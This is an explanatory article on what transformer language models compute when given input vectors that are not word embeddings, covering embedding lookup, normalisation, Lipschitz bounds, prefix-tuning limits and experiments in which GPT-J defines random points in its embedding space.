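# What a language model does with input vectors that are not words

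## How text enters a transformer, and how other vectors can be put in its place

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Text must be converted into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, before a transformer can process it. Ordinarily, each vector comes from a fixed table that the model acquired in training. But the transformer's layers multiply and add the numbers in the same way whether or not a vector comes from the table, so researchers can supply vectors that don't stand for any word. People have tried random numbers, blends of two words' vectors, vectors that an algorithm tuned for some purpose, and the output of networks that process images. The model always produces an output, but it is much harder to determine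 whether that output ever amounts to an interpretation of the vector.

### From a phrase to a next token

A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, the units of the model's fixed vocabulary: common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. Each token has a number. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) use the made-up numbers 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224 for the phrase "thanks for all the". In GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, "Hello world" becomes 15496 and 995, according to Hugging Face's documentation page *GPT-2*. A space before "Hello" changes the first number to 18435, because this tokenizer treats the space as part of the token. The numbers are only labels, so token 996 need not resemble token 995.

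The model then looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a table with one row for each vocabulary item. Each row is that item's token embedding, a vector learned during training. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and 768 numbers in each row, so its table holds about 38.6 million numbers. For the phrase above, the model copies four rows and works with those vectors from then on. GPT-2 also adds another vector to each one to mark its position in the text.

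The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (12 in the smallest GPT-2). Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step, and both add their output to the vector already there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularised the name "residual stream" for this running total. The residual stream at any position and depth is the sum of the original embedding and everything earlier layers have added.

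Attention moves information between positions. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, illustrate the need for it with two sentences: "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", and the same sentence ending in "too wide". The lookup returns the same row for "it" both times, though "it" is the chicken in one sentence and the road in the other. Only the surrounding words can make the difference. An attention head, one of several units that work side by side in a layer, multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It then scores how much position *i* should draw on position *j*:

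score(*i*, *j*) = (query of *i* · key of *j*) / √*d*

Here *d* is the number of components in each query and key vector. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values. Each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so "the" can receive information from "thanks", but not the reverse. An inserted vector can therefore affect the computation only at its own position and later ones.

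The feed-forward step works on one position at a time and computes FFN(x) = g(xW₁)W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices and g is a simple non-linear function. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common view of this step as a kind of memory. In this view, each column of W₁ detects a pattern, and the better the incoming vector matches that pattern, the more of a corresponding row of W₂ the step adds to the residual stream.

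After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for each vocabulary item, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. *LLM LE2 VT2026 Basics* (Heintz, 2026) gives an example in which the text "thanks for all the" yields probabilities of 0.70 for "fish", 0.10 for "memories" and 0.05 each for "support" and "help". To write text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again. Before the softmax, the program divides the scores by a number called the sampling temperature. At a low temperature it nearly always draws the top token, and at a high one it draws other tokens more often.

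Researchers also use the logit lens to inspect the model's intermediate layers. It applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer to show which tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. In an example in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model. A lack of interpretable predictions in early layers is therefore weak evidence that a vector has had no effect.

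### Why the vector need not be a row

There is a second way to write the lookup. Give each token a one-hot vector: a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the token's own place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this list by the embedding matrix picks out the token's row. Suppose a toy vocabulary has three tokens, each with two numbers:

| Token | Embedding |
|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, −0.5) |
| 2 | (1.0, 0.3) |
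| 3 | (−0.7, 0.8) |

The one-hot vector for token 2 is (0, 1, 0), and the product is 0 × row 1 + 1 × row 2 + 0 × row 3 = (1.0, 0.3). This is row 2, the same result that a lookup gives. Technical papers often start from the one-hot form. For instance, *Residual Matrix Transformers* (2025) defines a transformer's input as a matrix of one-hot columns. Software uses the lookup because it avoids multiplying by tens of thousands of zeros.

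The multiplication also works for a list that is not one-hot. For example, (0, 0.5, 0.5) gives (0.15, 0.55), which is not a row of the embedding matrix. Such an input vector is called an out-of-vocabulary vector. All the later steps work on it too. Queries, keys and values come from multiplying a vector by a matrix, which can be done with any vector of the right length. The pattern detectors in the feed-forward step and the normalisation layers that rescale vectors also work on any vector of that length. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (Marro, Evangelista and colleagues, 2025) makes this point formally. Its description of the transformer never uses the fact that the set of valid embeddings is finite, so moving outside the set requires no change to the model.

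GPT-2's embedding matrix has about 65 times as many rows as dimensions. Unless all those rows lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, a weighted sum of them (with negative weights allowed) can produce any vector, including pure noise. So a vector isn't necessarily a good input just because it is a mixture of word embeddings.

During training, only the first layer's input is restricted to rows of the embedding matrix. Once the first attention step has added its output, the residual stream at a position is a row plus something else, and the later layers are trained on such sums. Even for the first layer, "only rows" is slightly too strict for some models. Hugging Face's default settings for GPT-2 include a dropout rate of 0.1 on the embeddings, which sets about a tenth of their entries to zero at random during training. A model trained that way has processed many word vectors with some entries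 zeroed, but no vectors that began as something other than a word.

### Two ways to insert a vector, and one thing that is different

One method is to edit the embedding table. The researcher overwrites a token's row and then includes that token in an ordinary prompt, so the lookup returns the new vector. The researcher can also add a row. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* explains how to do this for a padding token in Llama models, by adding the token to the tokenizer and then enlarging the embedding matrix to match. Editing the table leaves the rest of the software unchanged, but the new vector appears wherever the token occurs. Some models, including GPT-2, also use the same table at the output to score candidates for the next token. In such a model, overwriting the row for "apple" also changes the probability that the model writes "apple", even in prompts that don't contain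 the token. An experimenter who misses this could mistake the effect of changing the output table for a response to the input.

The other method skips the lookup. Hugging Face's software has an option, `inputs_embeds`, that takes vectors in place of token numbers. The serving program vLLM has a similar option, described in *Prompt Embedding Inputs*. The user supplies an array with one row for each position and one column for each of the model's dimensions. In the chat version, vectors can sit between stretches of ordinary text, so a prompt can be "What does", then a vector, then "mean?". The software requires an array of the right shape but doesn't check where the numbers came from. vLLM's documentation warns that an array of the wrong shape may crash the server.

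Chat models expect special markers around each turn of a conversation. vLLM's plain completion interface does not add them to a prompt that arrives as vectors, so the user must embed them with the rest of the prompt. If the markers are missing, it is hard to tell whether an odd reply comes from their absence or from the inserted vectors. Both methods also require either a model whose weights the researcher can load or a server that accepts vectors as well as text.

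Activation steering uses similar arithmetic, but researchers add the vector to the residual stream at a later layer, such as the fifteenth. By then, the earlier layers have processed ordinary words, and the stream already contains information from context. The same vector would fit at the input, because the stream has the same width at every layer, but it may have a different effect there. A steering experiment therefore shows how the later layers respond to a vector, but not how the whole network would respond if that vector replaced a word's embedding.

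### Where the vectors come from

The simplest way to get a vector that is not a word is to displace a word's embedding, for example by adding noise, a small random amount, to each number in the embedding of "thanks". Ferrando and colleagues list adding noise among the common ways to measure how much a prediction depends on a given part of the input. A vector can also be drawn at random without starting from a word. For GPT-2, this means generating 768 random numbers and using them as the vector.

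Interpolation takes a point on the line between two embeddings. If *a* is the vector for "apples" and *b* the vector for "bananas", then (1 − *t*)*a* + *tb* moves from *a* to *b* as *t* goes from 0 to 1. Marro and colleagues inserted such points into questions about fruit.

In optimisation, the experimenter picks a desired output, freezes the model's weights, and uses gradient descent to adjust the vector until the model produces that output. A soft prompt is one or more vectors, usually made this way. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) contrasts it with a hard prompt, which has to be a string of actual tokens.

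The last source is another network, such as an image encoder that turns a photograph into vectors of the right length. These go in among the vectors for the words of a question about the photograph. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* mentions retrieval systems and encoders like this as typical sources.

How a vector was chosen affects what we can conclude from a result. Gradient descent, unlike random sampling, selects a vector because it produces the wanted output, so success shows that such a vector exists but little about the vectors around it.

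### What "out-of-distribution" does and does not imply

An input is out-of-distribution when it is unlike anything the model received in training. Nearly every out-of-vocabulary vector is out-of-distribution. The term describes how an input relates to the training data and does not predict the output. Two experiments on models from 2023 and 2024 show that the response to such an input need not be garbage.

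Melamed and colleagues used hard prompts, so every input vector was an ordinary row of the embedding matrix, but the sequence of tokens was unusual. They took a prompt such as "Describe the star formation process", collected 100 replies from the model Vicuna-7B, and searched for another string of tokens that would make those replies as likely as possible. The search produced gibberish that ended in "stars efect". They measured how far a prompt's replies departed from the original's using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The gibberish scored 4.4, while a fluent question that GPT-4 had inferred from the same replies, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", scored 16.3. The search selected the gibberish for this closeness, so the result is not evidence that typical gibberish works. Some of the strings also worked well on models not used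 in the search. With GPT-4 as judge, 75 of 100 got the top rating on Gemini Pro and 36 of 100 on Claude 3 Haiku.

In ordinary attention, every token counts once in the weighted sum. Marro and colleagues multiplied each token's contribution by an adjustable "duration", which is always 1 during training. They asked Llama 3 how many fruits a sentence mentioned, while shrinking the duration of its four "apple" tokens. As the duration changed, the favoured answer shifted smoothly among 1, 2, 3 and 4. They had expected either "4", since the number of tokens had not changed, or nonsense. Across 200 counting tasks, they found on average 190% more distinct answers than a model with a fixed count would give.

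They take this as a sign that the model handles fractions of a word, but a simpler explanation may be enough. Shrinking a token's duration lowers its share in every attention sum. If the model counts by the total weight that "apple" tokens receive, its count would fall regularly as the duration shrinks, without involving any notion of half an apple.

The same difficulty arises in all the work on out-of-vocabulary vectors, and it raises two questions. The first is whether the response depends on the vector in an orderly way, so that nearby vectors get similar responses and a given change has a predictable effect. If it does, the second question is whether the model has read the vector, meaning that its response contains information about that particular vector that the surrounding words did not supply.

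Every step in a transformer is a continuous function, so a small enough change to an input vector can only change the output probabilities a little. Showing that the model reads the vector requires more than this regularity. A prompt like "Are ★ red?", with a vector in place of the star, leaves few sensible replies besides "yes" and "no", whatever the vector is. If the model answers "yes" to a blend of the vectors for two fruits, and also to a vector of random numbers, the "yes" is a default answer that the question alone would have produced.

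## What the network computes for a vector it was never trained on

A transformer is continuous, so a small enough change to the input vector barely changes the output probabilities, but continuity doesn't limit how small that change must be. In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) suspect that the space between token embeddings is "highly jagged and unruly", because a model only receives discrete tokens in training. They offered this as a possible reason why soft prompts are hard to interpret, and didn't measure it. A continuous function can be jagged, so continuity doesn't rule this out. A network that answered "yes" to every vector would also be continuous, so continuity doesn't guarantee sensible output either.

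### How fast the output can change

Mathematicians measure gentleness with the Lipschitz constant. A function *f* has Lipschitz constant *K* if *K* is the smallest number for which

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *K* |*x* − *y*|

holds for every pair of inputs. A small *K* would be a real guarantee, because it would cap the effect of any change. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard attention has no finite *K* if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

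Their proof puts a zero vector at one position. Its query is then zero, so every score is zero and the head spreads its weight evenly. Nudging the vector slightly makes the scores differ, which moves weight towards some positions and away from others. The more spread out the other vectors are, the more abruptly the output changes. For example, if the vectors are single numbers, the learned matrices are all 1, and the three inputs are 10, −10 and 0, then the output at the third position is 0 and changes 67 times as fast as the third input. With 100 and −100 as the other inputs, it changes 6,667 times as fast.

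The problem goes away if the inputs stay within some fixed size, because any smooth function has a finite Lipschitz constant on a closed, bounded region. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that this restriction is mild for ordinary text, since a finite vocabulary allows only finitely many inputs. An experimenter who inserts arbitrary vectors can't rely on that, but the normalisation layers give similar protection by rescaling vectors. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) points out that these layers confine the inputs of attention to an ellipsoid whose size depends only on learned parameters. This limits the length of the vectors that attention receives, however long the inserted vector is.

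For attention in which each position can use only itself and earlier positions, Castin and colleagues proved that

*K* ≤ √3 · ‖*V*‖ · √(‖*A*‖² *R*⁴ (*n* + 1) + *n*)

where *n* is the number of tokens, *R* is the greatest length an input vector can have, *V* is the value matrix, *A* combines the query and key matrices, and the double bars give the most that a matrix can stretch a vector. The bound grows with the square root of the number of tokens. They also measured the sensitivity of attention layers in BERT, a 2018 Google model, on passages of up to 100 tokens from sources such as *Alice in Wonderland*. There it grew more slowly, roughly as the fourth root of *n*, although inputs built to be difficult did reach the square-root rate. In the trained GPT-2 it could grow even faster than the square root, apparently because the size of the normalised vectors varied with the length of the text.

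Normalisation adds its own sensitivity to small changes in the input. It divides the vector by a measure of its size, plus a small constant ε that prevents division by zero. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) bounds the Lipschitz constant of LayerNorm, a common type of normalisation, by its largest learned gain divided by √ε. At a common setting of ε = 0.00001, the bound is about 316 times the gain. It matters mostly for very small vectors, because a tiny absolute change can reverse their direction.

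Emadi found that attention can concentrate on fewer tokens without becoming less sensitive to its scores. Softmax's sensitivity depends on how evenly the weights can be split into two groups. Weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 are uneven, but they can be split into two groups that each sum to 0.5, so the sensitivity is at its maximum. In three training runs of 774-million-parameter models, the average largest weight rose from 0.01 to 0.17, but at least half of the attention patterns stayed close to maximum sensitivity at every layer and checkpoint sampled.

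Combining the bounds of a network's parts gives a bound for the whole network, but the result soon becomes too large to be useful. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of 145 million parameters under an enforced limit. With a bound below 10, the model predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time, against 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model required a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which rules out nothing of practical interest. The model seems to operate far below that ceiling, since its largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160. Theory therefore can't settle how jagged the space is, and only measurements on a particular model can show it.

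Generated text changes more abruptly than the token probabilities behind it. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%, a tiny change to the vector can reverse their order. A program that always takes the most probable token will then output the other one, and everything after it may differ too. An abrupt change in a reply is therefore poor evidence of an abrupt change inside the network.

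### What the length of a vector does

The length of an inserted vector affects the network quite differently from its direction. In most current models, each attention or feed-forward step normalises the vector, computes an update from the result, and adds this update to the original, unnormalised vector:

*x*′ = *x* + *f*(norm(*x*))

The type of normalisation in Llama and Qwen models is RMSNorm. It divides the vector by the root mean square of its components, then multiplies each component by a learned gain *g*:

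RMSNorm(*x*) = *g* · *x* / √(mean of the squared components + ε)

For any positive factor *c*, the step computes almost the same update *u* for *cx* as for *x*, because *c* cancels unless *cx* is so small that ε matters. The new vector is *cx* + *u*, which points the same way as *x* + *u*/*c*, so the update turns the vector less as *c* grows. If *x* and *u* both have length 1 and are at right angles, the update turns *x* by 45 degrees. If *x* is 40 times longer, the same update turns it by 1.4 degrees.

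The next step normalises this sum, so its input has nearly the same direction as the original *x*. The same happens at later layers, although the changes in direction can still add up with enough layers or large enough updates. In ordinary text, later layers work on what earlier layers have added, but at the position of a very long vector those additions are too small to matter, so each layer works on almost the raw input.

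Making an input vector 40 times longer does not make its effect on other positions 40 times larger, because those positions receive information from it through keys and values, which the model computes after normalisation. In GPT-2, a very long vector also makes the position vector added at the input negligible by comparison.

A small factor has the opposite effect. The update *u* keeps its size while *cx* shrinks, so *u* makes up most of the sum and the first layer's output takes over. This does not necessarily erase the inserted vector, because the first layer computed *u* partly from its direction. The direction only starts to fade when the vector is so short that ε dominates the division. In a model with 4,096 dimensions and ε at one millionth, this happens at a length of about 0.06. (In GPT-2, the added position vector takes over instead.)

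GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which, unlike RMSNorm, subtracts the mean of the components before rescaling and usually adds a learned bias at the end. The table sets the gain to 1 and the bias to 0, and leaves out ε except where that would mean dividing by zero.

| Input | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 6) | (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39) | (0.27, 0.54, 1.62) |
| (100, 200, 600) | (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39) | (0.27, 0.54, 1.62) |
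| (11, 12, 16) | (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39) | (0.83, 0.91, 1.21) |
| (5, 5, 5) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

Changing a vector's length does not affect the output of LayerNorm or RMSNorm. Adding the same number to every component changes the output of RMSNorm but not of LayerNorm, so in a model that uses LayerNorm throughout, such a shift does not affect the model's output, however large it is. For a zero vector, RMSNorm outputs zeros, which in a model without bias terms produce the evenly spread attention in Kim and colleagues' proof, but LayerNorm outputs its learned bias, so the first layer computes an ordinary-sized update from a vector that contains no information.

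Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, published a version of this derivation for models that take images. They call the slow turning of long vectors "representational inertia". The average text embedding had a length of 0.80 in Qwen2.5-7B and 1.38 in Qwen3-8B. The vectors that image encoders supplied were much longer, about 40 in LLaVA-1.5 and 57 in Qwen-2.5-VL. As the derivation predicts, the image vectors changed direction more slowly from layer to layer, and the difference was larger in models with a larger gap in length. *LatentLens* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Image vectors often kept a cosine similarity above 0.8 to their starting point through the middle layers, while text vectors often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

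Another explanation, from *LatentLens*, is that the image encoder has already done the work that the early layers do for text, leaving less to change. An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that vector length is at least part of the cause. They added a LayerNorm that shrank the image vectors to the length of text embeddings and trained the model with it. Image and text vectors then changed at more similar rates, and with Llama-3.2 as the language model, the average benchmark score rose from 59.0 to 62.0. However, training with the extra layer could have changed more than the length, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length.

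Li and colleagues' own data also contain a counterexample. In Ovis 2.5, the entries of the image vocabulary have an average length of 64, against 1.38 for text, yet image and text vectors turn at about the same rate. This is consistent with the algebra, which shows only that lengthening one vector leaves its update nearly the same. Li and colleagues also assume that updates are equally large for image and text vectors, but a model trained on long image vectors could learn to compute larger updates for them.

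Anyone who inserts random vectors has to choose their length. A vector of 4,096 numbers drawn from the standard normal distribution has a length close to 64, about 46 times that of an average Qwen3-8B embedding. If a model gives a dull answer to such a vector, the length may be the cause, so the experimenter should repeat the test with the vector rescaled.

### Why the training data leave the answer open

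It is hard to say whether the network's output for a vector is right, because for most vectors the training data don't define a right answer. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens that actually came next. Every prompt in that average is a sequence of real token embeddings. As Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) explain in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, a prompt that has zero probability in the training distribution contributes nothing to the loss, so the loss doesn't restrict the model's output for that prompt.

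One might hope that smoothness would fill the gaps, but it can't do so alone. Suppose that the vocabulary has two embeddings, each a single number, 0 and 1. The function

*q*(*x*) = 16*x*²(1 − *x*)²

is 0 at both embeddings and 1 halfway between them. If we add 1,000 × *q*(*x*) to the score of one output token, the model behaves exactly as before on all real text, yet at *x* = 0.5 it outputs that token with near certainty. Tong and colleagues give the same construction for any finite set of embeddings in any number of dimensions. They don't claim that a given transformer could represent this polynomial. It shows only that a perfect fit to the data and a smooth function are together not enough. What the model does at *x* = 0.5 depends on which functions its architecture can represent and which of these the optimiser happens to find.

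Their main argument concerns in-context learning, in which a prompt gives an instruction and some worked examples, and the model has to infer the task. An instruction is "unsupported" for a task if the training distribution never pairs the two. Their example is the Indian English use of "revert" to mean "reply", given to a model whose training data associate the word mostly with undoing changes. For each rival task *t* and the intended task *t**, they define a score:

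*r* = log [ p(instruction | *t*) / p(instruction | *t**) ]

A positive score favours the rival. For an unsupported instruction the denominator is zero, so the training distribution gives no usable value. Tong and colleagues therefore start from a supported instruction and move in a straight line through embedding space to the unsupported one:

*E*(*s*) = (1 − *s*) · *E*(supported) + *s* · *E*(unsupported), with *s* from 0 to 1

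Both ends are ordinary strings of tokens. The points between them are generally out-of-vocabulary vectors, to which a transformer can still assign scores. If it uses smooth components such as softmax and GELU (a common non-linear function), these scores are analytic, meaning that near every point a power series describes them exactly. The scores can then be continued along the whole line and reach a finite value at the far end. Since this value is finite, enough worked examples can outweigh it. In simplified form, their bound is

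error ≲ β · exp(−α*N* + *L* · *D*)

Here *N* is the number of examples, α is the evidence each one adds, *D* is the distance between the two instructions, *L* is the fastest rate at which the scores change along the line, and β collects factors that don't depend on *N*. Suppose *L* · *D* is 6 and α is 1. After 6 examples the evidence balances the largest harmful effect the odd instruction can have, and after 12 the exponential factor is about 0.0025.

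The argument assumes that the set of tasks is finite, that the examples distinguish the intended task from the others, and that the scores match the true probabilities at supported instructions. It also assumes that the prompt uses the same unsupported instruction in every example, because if the instruction varies, the penalties accumulate along with the evidence.

The continued values are another weak point. An analytic function's values on any short stretch of the line determine its values everywhere else. But the training data supply only isolated points, and as the polynomial shows, many analytic functions agree on those points and differ elsewhere. The continuation therefore depends on which function a particular transformer computes. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the result as a value the model selects rather than one the data identify. The value also belongs to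 an idealised reference predictor, so the real model's error also includes the gap between the model and that predictor.

They measured that gap in small transformers trained on three modular-arithmetic tasks, where they could compute the reference exactly. The table gives the largest difference in probability along the line, averaged over five models. Distance is in units of the typical separation between supported instructions.

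| Distance to the endpoint | Gap with 1 example | Gap with 64 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.099 |
| 0.5 | 0.253 | 0.192 |
| 1 | 0.323 | 0.459 |
| 4 | 0.525 | 0.562 |

Close to a supported instruction, the model follows the theory fairly well. At a distance of 1, it is off by nearly half the probability scale, and 64 examples don't help. The five models also varied a lot. The theory is thus most useful for small displacements, and it offers little reassurance about a vector far from every word. (Tong and colleagues also followed such lines through a Qwen3 model, an experiment that belongs with the work on points between words.)

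### How much a single vector can change

Another line of theory studies how much an inserted vector can control the output, rather than what the output should be. In principle, it can control a great deal. If the model always picks the top token, a prompt of one token from a vocabulary of size *V* can lead to at most *V* different continuations. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, constructed a transformer in which a single freely chosen vector can produce any of the *V*ᴺ possible sequences of *N* tokens. With a vocabulary of 10 and sequences of 3 tokens, the vector can produce 1,000 sequences, while a one-token prompt can produce at most 10. Each component of the vector encodes one output token, and the network reads the components in order.

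Real models have some of this extra range, though they aren't built this way. Petrov and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 tokens and got 24,426 different completions. When they varied one input vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences, and their search wasn't exhaustive.

There is nevertheless a strict limit on what the vector can do inside an attention head. Put a vector *s* in front of some text. Without it, position *i* gives position *j* the weight *A*ᵢⱼ, which is exp(scoreᵢⱼ) divided by the sum of such terms over all the visible text. The new vector adds one more term to this sum and leaves the others alone. If *a*ᵢ is the attention mass on the new vector, meaning the share of the head's weight that falls on it, then the weights on the text become

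*A*′ᵢⱼ = (1 − *a*ᵢ) · *A*ᵢⱼ

Suppose that "tomato" gave 60% of its attention to "salad" and 40% to "bowl". If the new vector takes half of the total, these become 30% and 20%, still in the ratio of three to two. No choice of *s* can make "bowl" overtake "salad". The head's output therefore changes from *t*ᵢ to

*t*′ᵢ = *a*ᵢ · *W*ᵥ*s* + (1 − *a*ᵢ) · *t*ᵢ

where *W*ᵥ is the value matrix. The vector pulls the output towards one fixed point, *W*ᵥ*s*, and the text only affects how strong the pull is. If the attention mass on the vector is close to zero, that head's output hardly changes, whatever *s* contains. (With a normalisation layer, *s* here stands for the normalised vector.)

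Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences with prefix-tuning, which trains extra vectors at every layer and is therefore at least as powerful as inserting them only at the input. They took a one-layer model that had learned to sort digits in ascending order and trained it to sort them in descending order. It reached 85% accuracy when they retrained all its weights, but 0% when they trained only a prefix, since descending order requires attention to the largest digits first. Another small model had learned four tasks and got each right about a quarter of the time, because the prompt didn't indicate which one to do. Adding a prefix of one vector trained for a particular task raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98%.

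A 40-layer model also combined two tasks it knew, sorting the digits and adding one to each, with 93% accuracy. Its accuracy was only 1% on a new task, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurred. These results suggest that an inserted vector mostly selects or combines abilities the model already has.

The limit on attention holds exactly only where the text's own vectors enter the layer unchanged. For a vector inserted at the input, that is the first layer. The inserted vector shifts the first layer's output, which changes what the second layer receives, so attention among the words can change from there on. Petrov and colleagues show that this indirect effect still allows a narrower range of changes than retraining the weights. The limit also doesn't cover the position of the inserted vector itself, which has its own query and can attend to the earlier text in a new pattern.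 Petrov and colleagues leave open the question of vectors placed after the text, because at deeper layers those vectors would already have absorbed information from the text.

The failures in small models also don't prove that large ones would fail. Petrov and colleagues mention a follow-up proof that, for some specially chosen weights, a prefix can make a transformer approximate any function from sequences to sequences without changing its attention pattern. Their toy experiments can't show whether the weights of a large pretrained model come anywhere near allowing this.

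## Asking a model to define random points in its embedding space

Researchers can test what a model does with an arbitrary vector by putting the vector where a word would go and asking the model to define it. Matthew Watkins did this thousands of times with GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with six billion parameters. In *Mapping the semantic void* (mwatkins, 2023), the first of several posts on the forum LessWrong, GPT-J defined random vectors as members of groups, royalty, holes, and small, flat, yellowish-white things. The definitions varied with the vector's distance from the average token. Watkins suggested that this pattern might be a crude ontology, a map of the model's most basic categories, but offered no explanation for it.

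### Where GPT-J's tokens lie

The *GPT-J 6B* model card lists 28 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The tokenizer uses 50,257 rows of the embedding matrix. Unlike GPT-2, GPT-J encodes position inside the attention step, so an inserted vector reaches the first layer unaltered.

Watkins found that token embeddings have an average length of about 2. Their mean, called the centroid, lies 1.718 from the origin. Tokens lie about 1.003 from the centroid, with 95% of them between 0.9 and 1.1 away, and the average distance between two tokens is 1.419.

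Watkins pictured the tokens in the overlap of two hollow shells, one around the origin and one around the centroid, and suspected that something had pushed them apart. Commenters replied that any round cloud of points looks like this in a high-dimensional space. A random point's squared distance from the centre is a sum of thousands of small terms whose variations largely cancel, so nearly all points end up at about the same distance. Two random directions are also nearly at right angles, so Pythagoras's theorem gives the other distances:

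distance between two tokens ≈ √(1.003² + 1.003²) = 1.003 × √2 = 1.418

distance from the origin ≈ √(1.718² + 1.003²) = 1.989

Both agree with the measurements. In three dimensions the averages would be similar, but individual pairs would vary far more, since two points on an ordinary sphere of this radius can be anywhere from 0 to 2.006 apart.

In the comments on the first post, leogao demonstrated the effect by drawing 10,000 points from a single 1,000-dimensional Gaussian distribution centred away from the origin. The points formed a shell of radius 100 around the origin and a much smaller shell around their own centre. Watkins accepted that the shells are not evidence of anything special about GPT-J's training.

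This geometry doesn't explain why the centroid is so far from the origin. If the tokens were 50,257 random vectors of length 1, their average would have a length of about 0.004. A possible cause comes from a question Xiao posted on Hugging Face's forum, *Should gpt-j-6B model's embedding layer have bias?* GPT-J's original code used a type of layer that by default adds the same learned vector, called a bias, to every token's embedding. If the people who converted the model to Hugging Face's format added the bias to every row, they would have shifted all the embeddings by the same amount in the same direction. This is a guess, because Xiao only asked whether the conversion had a bug.

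### The definitions at each distance

In the main survey, Watkins took 100 random points at each of 112 distances from the centroid, from 0.018 to about 22,000. For each point, Watkins overwrote a row of the embedding matrix and had GPT-J complete this prompt, with the vector between the single quotation marks:

A typical definition of '…' is "

| Distance from centroid | Typical definitions |
|---|---|
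| 0 | "a person who is not a member of a group" |
| 0.5 | members of groups or organisations |
| About 1 | mostly members of groups; also authority, states of being, being able to do something |
| 1 to 2 | religious groups, royalty, outcasts, landscape features, holes, animals |
| 2 to 200 | small things, often round, flat or pointed; metal, cloth, stone; plants |
| Over 500 | members of a group with some common characteristic |

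The definitions varied most at distances of 5 to 10, well outside the region where the tokens lie. Typical ones described a small bird or a pointed tool. Watkins sorted the definitions into themes using keywords chosen after reading them, so the themes are partly a matter of judgement. For example, the "holes" theme also included definitions containing "pierce" or "opening".

Changing the prompt changed the answers most near the centroid. When the prompt began "According to the dictionary", about 90% of the definitions at a distance of 0.1 from the centroid were "'to be' or 'to become'". With "According to the Oxford English Dictionary", 95% were "'to be' or 'to have'". Farther out, definitions about groups, holes and small objects reappeared. At a distance of 10,000, over three quarters of the definitions given with the first prompt were again about members of something.

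Watkins had first seen these themes in a study of spelling. Each letter of the alphabet had a direction in embedding space associated with words that begin with it. Subtracting some of that direction from a word's embedding made GPT-J get the first letter wrong, but GPT-J usually still defined the word correctly. For "hatred", Watkins multiplied the H direction by a factor *k* before subtracting it. Up to *k* = 10, GPT-J's definition was "a strong feeling of dislike or hostility", usually "toward someone or something". At 20 and 30 it became circular ("a feeling of hatred"), at 40 it described a person outside a particular group, and at 80 it described a period of time spent "in a state of being in love". Random directions had the same kind of effect, so the changes in definition were not due to spelling.

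In a later experiment, Watkins measured how far a point can move before GPT-J defines it differently. Adding a noise vector of length 0.1 to a random point usually left its definition the same word for word, and the longer the noise vector, the more often the definition changed. GPT-J's output therefore depends on the vector in an orderly way, at least over short distances.

Ten real words, including "trumpet", "thief" and "DNA", withstood much more noise. Traces of their definitions persisted even when the noise vector had length 4.6, over four times the word's own distance from the centroid. But when Watkins rescaled the noisy vectors to the word's original distance from the centroid, hardly any trace remained once they were more than 1 away from the word. Watkins also sampled 1,000 random points at distances between 0.9 and 1.1 from the centroid, where the tokens are. Of their definitions,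 62.9% were about membership, 13.4% about being able to do something, 10.5% about making something and 6.9% about states of being. Almost none were as specific as the definitions GPT-J gives for words like "broccoli".

### What normalisation explains

Several commenters suspected normalisation, which leaves the first layer with little more than the vector's direction. A random step of length *r* from the centroid is nearly at right angles to the line from the origin to the centroid, so the new point's cosine similarity with the centroid is

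cosine ≈ 1.718 / √(1.718² + *r*²)

The cosine similarity between a random point at distance *r* from the centroid and the centroid itself is about 0.998 at *r* = 0.1, 0.86 at 1, 0.32 at 5 and 0.02 at 100. These figures are approximate because GPT-J's normalisation subtracts a mean and applies learned gains as well as rescaling the vector. At 0.1, every random point has nearly the same direction as the centroid, and GPT-J gives them all nearly the same definition. By 5, the random step makes up about 95% of the normalised vector's length, which is consistent with the more varied definitions at that distance.

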